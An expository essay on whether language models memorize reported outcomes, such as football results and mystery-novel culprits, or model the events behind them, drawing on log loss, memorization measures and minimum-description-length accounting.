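# Memorizing Reported Outcomes or Modeling the Events Behind Them

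## Predicting text that reports what happened

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast collection of books, web pages, news stories and reference works, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Much of that text reports how something turned out, such as who won a match, which candidate took a seat, or where a share price closed. A network can learn to predict such reports by storing the outcome, as a person remembers a score, or by modeling the process behind it, as a person who knows both teams can make a fair forecast before the match. Both methods produce good predictions on the training text, but only a model of the process helps predict a match that hasn't been played yet.

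### How training scores a prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model picks up knowledge of language and the world during pretraining, the main stage of training, by predicting each next token in vast amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that actually comes next.

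The score is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, measured in bits. Courses usually derive it from cross-entropy, a more general formula that compares two probability distributions. According to a lecture from Vassar College (2025), the correct distribution here is 1 for the actual next word and 0 for all the others, so only the logarithm for the actual word remains.

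A report of the 2022 men's football World Cup final, in which Argentina beat France, might contain the words "the trophy went to", followed by "Argentina" (treating the name as one token). If the network gave that name a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.95 it is about 0.07 bits. If the network put 0.95 on France and 0.05 on Argentina, the loss is about 4.3 bits. Unfounded confidence therefore raises the average loss. Over many evenly matched finals, putting 0.95 on an arbitrary side and 0.05 on the other gives an average loss of about 2.2 bits per match, compared with 1 bit for giving each side one half.

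After scoring a batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the right tokens more probability. This raises the probability of "Argentina" in that context, but the log loss doesn't determine how. The model could improve its prediction by learning more about the two teams or by storing the result of their December match.

*High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes a working compressor in which sender and receiver hold identical copies of a language model. Storing the true next token takes a number of bits equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the receiver decodes each token in turn by running the same model over the text recovered so far. Minimizing log loss therefore amounts to making the compressed text as short as possible, as *Language Modeling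 Is Compression* (2023) concludes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) cautions that the theory linking prediction to compression is idealized and does not yet yield guarantees for any concrete language model. This matters because some of the boldest claims about what language models learn start from compression.

### The event, its outcome and the texts that repeat it

The final took place once and had one outcome, but many texts state that outcome. Reporters filed stories that night, and since then the result has gone into biographies of Lionel Messi, lists of past champions, quiz books and arguments on fan forums. The part of each text that says how the event turned out is its reported outcome. The writers learned that Argentina had won by watching the match or by reading someone who had watched it, and nothing they wrote affected the result.

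The writer of a report may already know the outcome, while a network predicting the report has only the preceding text. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a medical example. A report describes a patient who has developed confusion and tremors, then continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor had the laboratory result when writing the next word. In the example, the network gives 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal", and the actual word is "normal". The loss is about 2.3 bits, compared with about half a bit if the word had been "elevated". Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes "normal" more likely.

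The reporter chose the adjectives in a report, so predicting them means predicting the reporter, while facts such as the ammonia level and the final score came from outside the writer's head. Tom Shlomi, commenting on an online essay by Yudkowsky, observed that texts often give the outcome before they describe the events that led to it. If a match report gives the result in its headline, the network can copy the winner's name from there when it appears again in the fourth paragraph. The first mention of an outcome in a text is therefore the real test of whether the network can predict it.

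### The argument that the task has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that essay against a common belief. People wrote the text on the internet, the belief runs, and a language model learns to imitate that text, so it can get no smarter than the people who wrote it. One commenter had heard as much from skilled engineers at Google. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that imitation is the wrong description of the task (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models). Some text records the results of experiments or the news of a particular day, he wrote, where "maybe no human would be smart enough" to predict what came next. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

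1. Training lowers log loss on all the tokens in the training text, and some of those tokens state outcomes.
2. The world settled those outcomes, and the writers only observed them.
3. For some of the events, perhaps no human could have predicted the outcome in advance.
4. A network that gave the true outcomes of such events more probability than any human forecaster could have given them would have a lower log loss.
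5. The training task therefore goes on favoring better prediction after a network has matched the best human.

His clearest example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short string of characters, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write such a list by picking each text first and then computing its hash. But someone predicting the list from left to right sees the hash first and has to reverse the function to know what text follows. Predicting the list therefore takes more skill than anyone has, even though writing it takes no special skill.

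The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* makes the same point with chess. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, then a network could lower its loss by learning to play as well as Stockfish, even if a person typed the moves into a web page. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal, raised the opposite case. If a network is trained only on games between humans, the best prediction of the next move is the move a human would make, including mistakes, so Stockfish would easily beat the network. The two cases are compatible because how far a prediction task extends beyond human ability depends on what determined the tokens, which in a match report is the match itself.

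There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, however, because an outcome that no human could have predicted may be one that nothing could have predicted. A strong enough predictor would recover the text behind a hash, since the hash determines that text for all practical purposes. But two team sheets do not determine a score, so past a certain point, more intelligence will not lower the loss on the winner's name if the predictor has only what anyone could have known before kick-off. The argument depends on events between these extremes, where people forecast badly but a better forecast was possible. Such events surely exist, but the argument does not establish how many bits they account for.

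### From the task to what the network learns

Yudkowsky credited part of his idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In *Ilya Sutskever* (March 2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of text have causes in the world, such as people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a network that compresses those statistics well enough must have learned something about their causes.

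Sutskever had said much the same earlier that month to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in a conversation they recorded the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world. As evidence, he cited a small network that OpenAI had trained, before the GPT series, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. OpenAI's researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked whether the review was favorable.

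This is a stronger claim than the five steps above. Those concern what would lower the loss, while Sutskever's concerns what a network ends up containing. The sentiment neuron does support a modest version of it. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects word after word, in review after review, and a stored list of old reviews would not reveal it for a new one. The winner of one particular final affects far fewer words, and they are the same words each time. It does not follow that a network treats both in the same way. (Whether the understanding Sutskever had in mind would have to be causal is a further problem.)

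The sharpest objections came from people who accepted much of what Yudkowsky had written. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on the game that wins a third of the time does no better than random play, so the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by it. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made the more general point that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function would ideally require. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but we learn little about people from the fact that success would require godlike powers.

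Kulveit also emphasized that a network has limited computation and parameters, and that training can at best make good use of them. Ward A, another commenter, noted that the loss counts every token equally, whereas people care about a tiny minority of them, such as the country that follows "Nairobi, the capital of". In a match report, the winner's name is one token among hundreds. Learning to forecast football may reduce the loss on that token by a fraction of a bit, and the same parameters might reduce the total loss more if used to predict ordinary prose.

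Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had been rebutting one specific argument, that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this argument fails, though he still thought parts of the essay's reasoning were invalid. Other versions of the case are also limited. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* allows that a network's architecture may be unable to hold a good chess engine, and *If Anyone Builds It* grants that nothing in its medical example shows that language models will learn such patterns well enough to automate science. The remaining claim is that the loss can keep falling as a network improves beyond human ability. Whether a given network gets that far is an empirical question.

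Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct predictions of how news stories turn out with the forecasts it reaches by predicting how a person would reason, step by step, about what happens next. If the imitated reasoning gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. He expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model has tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. The comparison is sensible, but it works only for stories whose outcomes the model has not already memorized.

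### Outcomes already in the training text

A network can also lower its loss more simply, by memorizing the outcome. By the time developers assemble the training data, many documents report Argentina's victory. A network that has stored this fact can assign a probability of 0.95 or more to "Argentina" wherever a text calls for the winner of that final. On those tokens, it will do better than any honest forecaster could have done the day before the match. Step 4 of the argument is still literally true, but the network need not contain anything about football beyond the fact that Argentina won. Recall is predicting an event's outcome from stored information about that outcome. A network cannot use recall on the first report of an event in its training, but it can on later ones, and famous events have many reports.

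Sutskever's favorite illustration has this weakness. In his conversation with Huang, he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. Sutskever said that the better the prediction of that name, the better the understanding of the text. This is persuasive for a novel that nobody has discussed. It is less persuasive for a well-known one such as Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), in which the murderer turns out to be the narrator, Dr Sheppard. The book is famous because so many readers fail to see this coming, and many plot summaries, study guides and essays on crime fiction name him. A network that has stored one sentence from one of those summaries can predict the name on the last page without using any of the clues.

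*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) turned the illustration into a test and credited the conversation with Huang as the inspiration. Gupta collected mystery novels and short stories, including *Roger Ackroyd*, from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and asked three OpenAI models to name the culprit. GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 82.7 percent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1 percent. Gupta acknowledged that the models had most likely trained on the stories and on notes about them, and so had probably memorized the culprits. He had looked up most of the answers himself in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides.

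To get around this, he changed the characters' names. Accuracy fell noticeably when he swapped all the names in a story, and less when he substituted Harry Potter characters or film stars. The losses were still small. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a later benchmark of detective reasoning, puts the drop for GPT-4o at roughly 1 to 3 percent. This is evidence against the simplest kind of recall, in which the model repeats a stored name, but much weaker evidence against recall of the plot. The setting, the events and most of the prose stay the same, so a model that has stored "the narrator did it" only needs to find the narrator's new name.

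The models may have read the culprit's name in the stories, without needing memory or deduction. According to *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), another test built on detective stories, Gupta's models received the full texts. Gupta does not describe cutting the stories off before the detective names the culprit. A fairer test of Sutskever's claim would use a mystery that nobody had yet summarized, with the last chapter removed.

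## What counts as recalling an outcome and what counts as modeling the event

A network that names Dr Sheppard as the murderer gives the same answer whether it remembered the culprit or worked it out from the clues. The two cases differ in which information the network used and how the network acquired it.

Recall uses stored information about the outcome of one particular event, learned from training texts that revealed it. A process model is anything in the network that predicts outcomes from features of the event and also works for events whose outcomes the network never saw. For a football match, these features include the two squads, their recent results and the venue, all known before kick-off. Some predictions require neither recall nor a process model. Roughly a quarter of football matches end in a draw, and a network that gives a draw a probability of one quarter in every match is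 using only the base rate.

A process model can be crude and need not be causal. A rule that favors the team with the better recent record qualifies. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having an internal algorithm for answering a large and possibly unlimited set of questions in a reasonable time. A process model of football is knowledge of this kind, whereas remembering who won the 2022 final lets someone answer only one question, however it is worded.

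An ideal experiment for separating recall from modeling would train one network on all the text and a second on the same text minus everything that reveals who won the final. If the first gives Argentina a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.5, recall has saved about 0.93 bits on that name (the base-2 logarithm of 0.95 divided by 0.5). Anything the second network achieves beyond the base rate must come from a process model. Retraining a large model for every event would be far too expensive, so researchers use cheaper methods, which do not all measure the same thing.

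### Memory for wording and memory for facts

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces a stretch of training text exactly, from factual memorization, where it gets the content right in different words. A model that can finish a sentence from one newspaper's report of the 2022 World Cup final, including the winner, has memorized that sentence verbatim. If it can also answer "Who won the World Cup in 2022?", it has memorized the fact. Both are forms of recall, but verbatim memory lowers the loss only where that sentence appears again, while factual memory helps in every text that mentions the result.

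A model can recall an outcome without modeling the event behind it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) examines whether a model that has memorized "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" can also complete "Barack Obama is from". Adding an ellipsis to the memorized wording reduced accuracy from 98 to 95 percent. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which trained models on biographies, cautions that a model may reproduce its training text exactly yet be unable to answer questions about it. Models answered better when the training data presented the same facts in varied forms. *Hubble* (2025) found that models also learn specific wording. After researchers inserted as few as four copies of one of two paraphrases into the training text, the models began to favor that version.

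Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested both kinds of memory on events that never happened. They had GPT-4o invent the events, write a structured fact sheet for each one, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. Models trained on the fact sheets soon predicted them almost perfectly, but they gained less on multiple-choice questions about the facts than models trained on the more varied documents. The set of fact sheets was also much smaller, so training repeated it more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of uniform wording.

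Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, by only slightly less than on the events they had included. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from stored facts and how much from learning what such documents are generally like, and they suspect that the invented events overlap. Some of the gain may even come from a process model, because the way GPT-4o makes up events determined these "outcomes", and a model can learn that from examples.

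### Three technical measures

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when it is prompted with a passage that precedes the string in the training data and always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

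Exact reproduction can also come from good prediction. To see how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, compared with 40 percent for a model of similar size that had trained on them. Shorter text is easier to reproduce by prediction alone. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on ten-token endings from Wikipedia. It reproduced endings from outside its training data roughly 24 percent as often as endings from inside. They therefore claim memorization only when the model gives a passage a higher probability than it gives comparable unseen text. With 99 unseen passages and a tolerance of 5 percent for false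 claims, for example, the passage must be more probable than the fifth most probable unseen one.

The name of a match's winner is far shorter than a ten-token ending. With two teams to choose from, a network with no memory of the match would be right about half the time, so a correct answer on a single match is very weak evidence of recall.

Counterfactual memorization comes closer to the ideal experiment. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

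memorization of x = average performance on x when the training data includes x − average performance on x when it does not

where performance is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. They adapted the idea from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which had applied it to the labels in classification tasks. To estimate it, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, then, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. News reports of specific events scored fairly high. Notices written from a template scored low, because the models could learn the template from other notices.

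Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. If the researchers remove one report of the World Cup final, thousands of others remain, so the removal has almost no effect on the model and the report scores close to zero. The score is therefore lowest for famous events, whose outcomes the model is likely to recall best. To measure recall of an outcome, the researchers would have to remove every text that reveals it.

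Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affects predictions of another. In one pair, both documents reported a preseason ice hockey match in which Anaheim beat Phoenix 3–2 in a shootout. Training on one report raised accuracy on the other by about 7 percentage points. The two reports share much of their wording, so we can't tell from this gain whether the models had stored the score.

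Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memory in bits. Unintended memorization is the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond information about the process that generated the data. Their example is a training text that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic could produce the number without having stored it, so the number should not automatically count as memory of that text. An earlier, statistical version of the definition comes from *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). In practice, Morris and colleagues let a reference model stand in for the process and ask how many bits the trained model saves beyond it:

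unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts better

If a good forecaster gave Argentina a probability of 0.5 before the World Cup final and the trained model gives it 0.95, unintended memorization is 0.93 bits, the same as in the ideal experiment. This result depends heavily on the reference. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used as their reference a larger model trained on a much larger collection that included the same data. Such a model would probably have stored the winner of the final too, which would reduce unintended memorization to about zero. For reported outcomes, the reference should therefore be a forecast made before the event.

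### Conflicting results from the same training runs

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, applied several measures to the same training runs and got contradictory results. They trained Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, repeatedly on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar, and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies.

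Under their first measure, which is related to extraction, a string is memorized once the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. The most frequent string reached the threshold after 6 passes through the data, the next most frequent after 10 and the rarest after 12. Under the counterfactual measure, memorization begins when the loss falls below that of a model trained without the string, and the order was reversed, with the rarest string first. Frequent strings share more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model trained without them can still predict them well.

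Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which begins only when the model's loss on a string falls below the lowest value that a model trained without the string ever reaches. They give the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who memorize the same German paragraph. The English speaker relies more on memory because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. The rarest string also came first under contextual memorization, though Ghosh and colleagues report an exception and note that the order depends on the language. With more training data, more strings counted as memorized under the fixed threshold, but memorization decreased under the other two measures. Ghosh and colleagues did not include unintended memorization in the comparison, which similarly depends on what the reference model can already predict.

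The fixed threshold measures how well the model predicts a string, and the counterfactual measure shows how much that prediction depends on having the string in training. If we applied them to match reports one document at a time, the threshold would pick out reports of the World Cup final, while the counterfactual measure would pick out the report of a third-division match that only one local paper covered. Leaving something out of training is the right way to measure recall of outcomes, as long as we remove the outcome itself and not just one of thousands of reports of it.

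### Hard cases

The definitions are easiest to apply when a network has stored either the winner's name or nothing. In the cases below, it has stored information other than the winner's name.

| Case | What the network stores | What it computes | Unseen events it would help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multiplication table | The 81 products of one-digit numbers | Nothing | None alone; any product, as part of long multiplication |
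| Printed tide table | Time and height of each high and low water at one port for a year | Nothing | None beyond the printed dates |
| Semi-final result from a remembered finalist | Which teams played in the final | Semi-final winners go through | No future match |
| Match result from a remembered league table | Each team's points | Which results add up to those points | No future match |
| Vague memory that a team was strong that year | A rough rating of the team | A comparison with the opponent | The team's other matches around that time |
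| Forecast from remembered betting odds | The odds on each match | Probabilities from the odds | Any match whose odds it has stored or finds in the text |

Recall can be part of a more general procedure. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a person who knows the one-digit multiplication table by heart and uses it to speed up a longer calculation. The procedure for combining the memorized products works even for numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

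Tide tables are an odder case, because they list outcomes in advance. Agencies compute them from the motions of the moon and sun and from past measurements at the port. A network that had stored a table could predict next Tuesday's high water by recall, since the table states each tide separately and the agency did all the modeling. A test that went by dates alone would wrongly count this as forecasting. "An outcome the network never saw" must therefore mean an outcome that no training text gave, whether as a report or as a prediction. The network could predict tides only up to the last date in the table. GPT-2 also seems to recall the digits of pi rather than compute them. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the model gave the first 25 digits correctly when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". A short program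 can compute any number of digits, and its output wouldn't depend on how the request was phrased.

If a network has stored the fact that Argentina played in the 2022 World Cup final, that fact implies that Argentina won its semi-final. The points totals from a group can sometimes reveal the winner of every decided match. In one group at the 2018 World Cup, Croatia finished with nine points, Argentina with four, Nigeria with three and Iceland with one. Each team played three matches, with three points for a win and one for a draw, so Croatia must have won all of theirs. The other three teams got their points from their two matches against each other, so Argentina had a win and a draw, Nigeria a win and a defeat, and Iceland a draw and a defeat. The draw was therefore between Argentina and Iceland, which means that Argentina beat Nigeria and Nigeria beat Iceland.

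Both inferences count as recall, even if the network never trained on a report of the match, because the finalists and the points exist only once the matches are over. Removing every report of a semi-final from the training data would not be enough to hide its result. Still, outcomes that a network has to infer may be harder to recall than outcomes it has stored directly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo-7B and tested memorization, generalization to paraphrases, and generalization that required combining facts. Predictions improved immediately on all three tests, but least when facts had to be combined.

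A vague memory that Argentina was strong in 2022 combines recall and modeling. It would help the network predict Argentina's other matches around that time, including any whose results it never saw, as a process model should. But the network may rate Argentina highly partly because Argentina won the World Cup. In the ideal experiment, the training data would no longer reveal who won the final, and any part of the rating that disappeared as a result would count as recall.

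Bookmakers' odds can be converted into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on one team and 2.00 on the other, meaning that a winning bet of one pound pays back that many pounds. The reciprocals are about 0.56 and 0.50, which add up to more than 1 because the bookmaker keeps a margin. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. This conversion counts as a process model, because odds are a feature of the match before kick-off and the method works for matches whose results the network never saw. It models very little of the match itself, since the bookmaker has already done most of the forecasting. Odds differ from the tide table in that they leave the outcome uncertain, although very little uncertainty remains when one team is at 1.01.

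### Could the whole network be a table?

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out an objection that would eliminate the distinction between recalling an outcome and modeling the event. A lookup table lists an output for each input, and any finite function can be written as one. A language model that accepts text up to some maximum length is a finite function. So a network with billions of parameters may be just a very large lookup table, and calling part of it a process model may add nothing.

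In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of limited length. Aaronson accepts that such a lookup table could exist in principle, because it is finite, but notes that its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 10^400 entries for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10^122 bits. Real networks have far less capacity than that. Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, which would give a ten-billion-parameter model 36 billion bits if the figure holds at that size. A network that predicts well across a huge range of inputs must therefore use the same parameters for many of them.

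The same reasoning applies to football. Suppose a forecaster describes each match by ten features, each with ten possible levels. A complete table has ten billion rows, while a formula that adds up the features needs about ten weights. Both could give the same forecast for every match. But training can fill in only the rows for matches that took place, whereas the formula, once fitted to those matches, can also forecast combinations of features that have never occurred. Someone could use the formula to fill in the blank rows, and the table would then forecast just as well, but as with the tide table, all the modeling would have been done before the results were stored.

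Even if the objection is right that a table could give the same answers, size and performance on unseen events still distinguish recall from modeling. The only exception is a small, complete table, such as the one-digit products, because it leaves no unseen cases to test and takes so little space to store that the network's size can't be used to distinguish them either.

### Rules with stored exceptions

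Recall and process models are the ends of a range, and a network can combine them. In November 2022, Saudi Arabia beat Argentina 2–1 in the World Cup group stage, which almost nobody had expected. A network could learn the general rule that strong teams usually beat weaker ones and store that match as an exception. It would use the rule for typical matches, including future ones, and recall the upset. It could also store only part of the exception. If it retained only that the group began with an upset, it might use that memory to adjust the rule's forecast, raising Saudi Arabia's probability of winning from 0.05 to 0.4.

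Studies of trained models find similar mixtures. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts the text that models reproduce into three categories. Recitation covers text with many copies in the training data, reconstruction covers text that follows a template, such as a repeating or incrementing sequence, and recollection covers everything else. Reconstruction may need very little stored detail, although it passes the test for extraction. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the output of the Pythia models with phrases in their training data and found the strongest signs of memorization in factual question answering. Memorization increased with model size only on that task, while larger models produced more novel text in translation and reasoning. Asking who won a match is factual question answering, so we should expect a good deal of recall when the match is well known.

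Memorizing exceptions can also help a learner with new cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that many kinds of case are too rare in the training data to reveal a pattern, and that a learner may have to memorize those examples to come close to the best possible performance on new data. But during training, a useful rare example is statistically indistinguishable from a mislabeled one, according to *SoK* (2023). A surprising result poses much the same problem. Saudi Arabia's win may have been luck or early evidence that its tactics worked against strong teams, and one match is not enough to tell which.

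## How many bits recall saves and how many a process model saves

A network uses memory to store the rule that strong teams usually win, and more memory to store an exception such as Saudi Arabia's victory. The rule is worth storing if it leaves fewer results to store separately. Information theory provides a way to measure this tradeoff.

### The shortest description of the data

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, noted that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of observations depends on the model that one assumes produced them. He proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. This is the minimum description length principle, and its simplest form uses a two-part code. One part states a hypothesis H, and the other states the data D with the help of that hypothesis:

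description length = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. When the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is its total log loss on the data.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. Newton's law relates the two columns by a simple curve. Someone who states the heights and the curve's coefficients can then record each measured time as a small deviation from the curve, which for a long table takes far fewer bits than writing out every time in full. A more complicated curve could pass through every point exactly, but stating all its coefficients would use up the bits it saved.

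Grünwald also compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second has about four times as many zeros as ones, in no particular order, and a code that uses this proportion shortens it to about 7,200 bits. The third comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence.

Recall can save bits even on coin tosses. Suppose the training data contained those same 10,000 tosses a hundred times over. Encoding them with a probability of one half for each toss would take a million bits. Storing the sequence once and referring back to it would take little more than 10,000 bits, but new tosses would be no easier to predict.

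Grünwald calls the two-part version of the principle crude, both in the tutorial and in a chapter title of his textbook, *The minimum description length principle* (2007). The problem is L(H), because the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another. Any figure for the number of bits needed to state a model is therefore only a rough guide.

### Four totals

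The following calculation is idealized. Suppose that N events have taken place, that the training data contain n accurate reports of each, and that the predictor always knows which event a report is about. A predictor that knows only the base rates has an average log loss of h0 bits per outcome, and stating those rates takes almost no bits. A process model averages h1 bits per outcome, and stating the model takes K bits. A table is a list of stored outcomes.

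| Method | Bits stored | Bits paid over all reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | About 0 | N·n·h0 | N·n·h0 |
| Process model alone | K | N·n·h1 | K + N·n·h1 |
| Table alone | N·h0 | 0 | N·h0 |
| Process model and table | K + N·h1 | 0 | K + N·h1 |

A predictor without a table must use bits to encode the outcome again in every report, which is why n appears in its total. A table stores each outcome once, using h0 bits on average, because a good code gives common outcomes short entries and rare outcomes long ones. A predictor with the table can then give the right outcome a probability of 1 in every report.

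If the predictor also has a process model, the table only needs to record what the model leaves uncertain. If the model gives a favorite a 0.8 probability of winning and the favorite wins, recording the result takes 0.3 bits. Recording Saudi Arabia's upset of Argentina takes 4.3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.05. The average over all events is h1, so the table shrinks from N·h0 to N·h1 bits. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) makes a similar division. It treats training a language model as constructing a two-part code, and it represents language as a syntax model with a fixed set of parameters plus a separate store of factual knowledge of no fixed size.

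With one report per event, a table costs the same as using base rates, and it is cheaper from the second report on. Comparing it with a process model is more interesting. The table alone has the lower total when N·h0 is less than K + N·n·h1, which is the same as

n > (h0 − K/N) / h1

If outcomes are noisy, h1 is close to h0 and the right-hand side is close to 1 or below it. With h0 at 1.5 bits and h1 at 1.4, the table takes fewer bits in total by the second report of each event, even if the model takes no bits to state. With h1 at 0.05 bits, a model that took no bits to state would have the smaller total until there were thirty reports of each event. If h1 is zero, the model's total stays at K no matter how many reports there are, so a model with K below N·h0 always takes fewer bits than the table.

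A network can also have both. Adding a process model to a full table lowers the total when

K < N·(h0 − h1)

This condition doesn't depend on the number of reports. Without a table, the model would only have to beat base rates, which it does when K is less than N·n·(h0 − h1). With a hundred reports per event, it could then take up a hundred times as many bits and still be worthwhile. Recall therefore removes most of the reason to use a process model for prediction, since a network that has memorized the outcomes doesn't need to forecast them again. The model is still useful for storing the outcomes in fewer bits.

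### What no forecast can remove

Some of a process model's h1 bits of log loss come from flaws that a better model would not have. The rest come from irreducible uncertainty and would remain even under the best possible forecast made before the event.

If a home team will win a match with probability 0.9 and draw with probability 0.1, a forecaster who states exactly those probabilities has a log loss of 0.15 bits after a win and 3.3 bits after a draw, or 0.47 bits on average. A forecaster who is certain of a home win has zero loss after a win and infinite loss after a draw. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, uses this match to argue that a single result can't show which of two forecasts was better. Averaged over the possible results, log loss (which he calls the ignorance score) is always lowest when the forecast gives the true probabilities, so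 no forecast of this match can have an expected loss below 0.47 bits.

Once the match has ended, a network that has stored the result incurs no loss when predicting it in later reports. A process model on its own, however good, still incurs a loss of at least the irreducible uncertainty each time. Only recall removes that part of the loss, and only for events that have already happened.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real match, but bookmakers' odds give an upper estimate of the irreducible uncertainty, since the best possible forecast must be at least as good. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared closing odds, the last ones offered before kick-off, with open-book forecasts that seven language models made two hours before kick-off. Over 104 matches, the odds had an average loss of about 1.22 bits, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 1.38. No model beat the odds by a margin that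 remained significant after the planned statistical correction. A better forecast may exist but is evidently hard to find. *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast* (2020) suggests one reason. Matches have so few goals that chance has a large effect on scores, so past scores are an unreliable guide to the teams' strength.

### A football season

England's Premier League has 20 teams, and each plays every other team at home and away, which makes 380 matches a season. About a quarter of them ended in draws over the ten seasons from 2009–10 to 2018–19. Home teams win more often than visitors, and a typical split is 46 percent home wins to 29 percent away wins. These base rates leave

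h0 = 0.46 × 1.12 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.29 × 1.79 ≈ 1.53 bits per match

where the second number in each product is the log loss when that result occurs.

*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) gives the log loss of probabilities derived from the bookmaker Bet365's odds in the second half of each of those seasons. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the log loss averages about 1.37 and ranges from 1.31 to 1.44 across the seasons. If h1 is 1.37 for the whole season, knowledge as good as the bookmaker's saves 0.16 bits per match, or about 61 bits over 380 matches. Rating each of the 20 teams on an eight-point scale would take roughly the same number of bits, at 3 bits per team.

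If K is 60 bits, the four totals for one season are these:

| Reports per match | Base rates | Process model alone | Table alone | Process model and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 581 | 581 | 581 | 581 |
| 2 | 1,163 | 1,101 | 581 | 581 |
| 10 | 5,814 | 5,266 | 581 | 581 |
| 100 | 58,140 | 52,120 | 581 | 581 |

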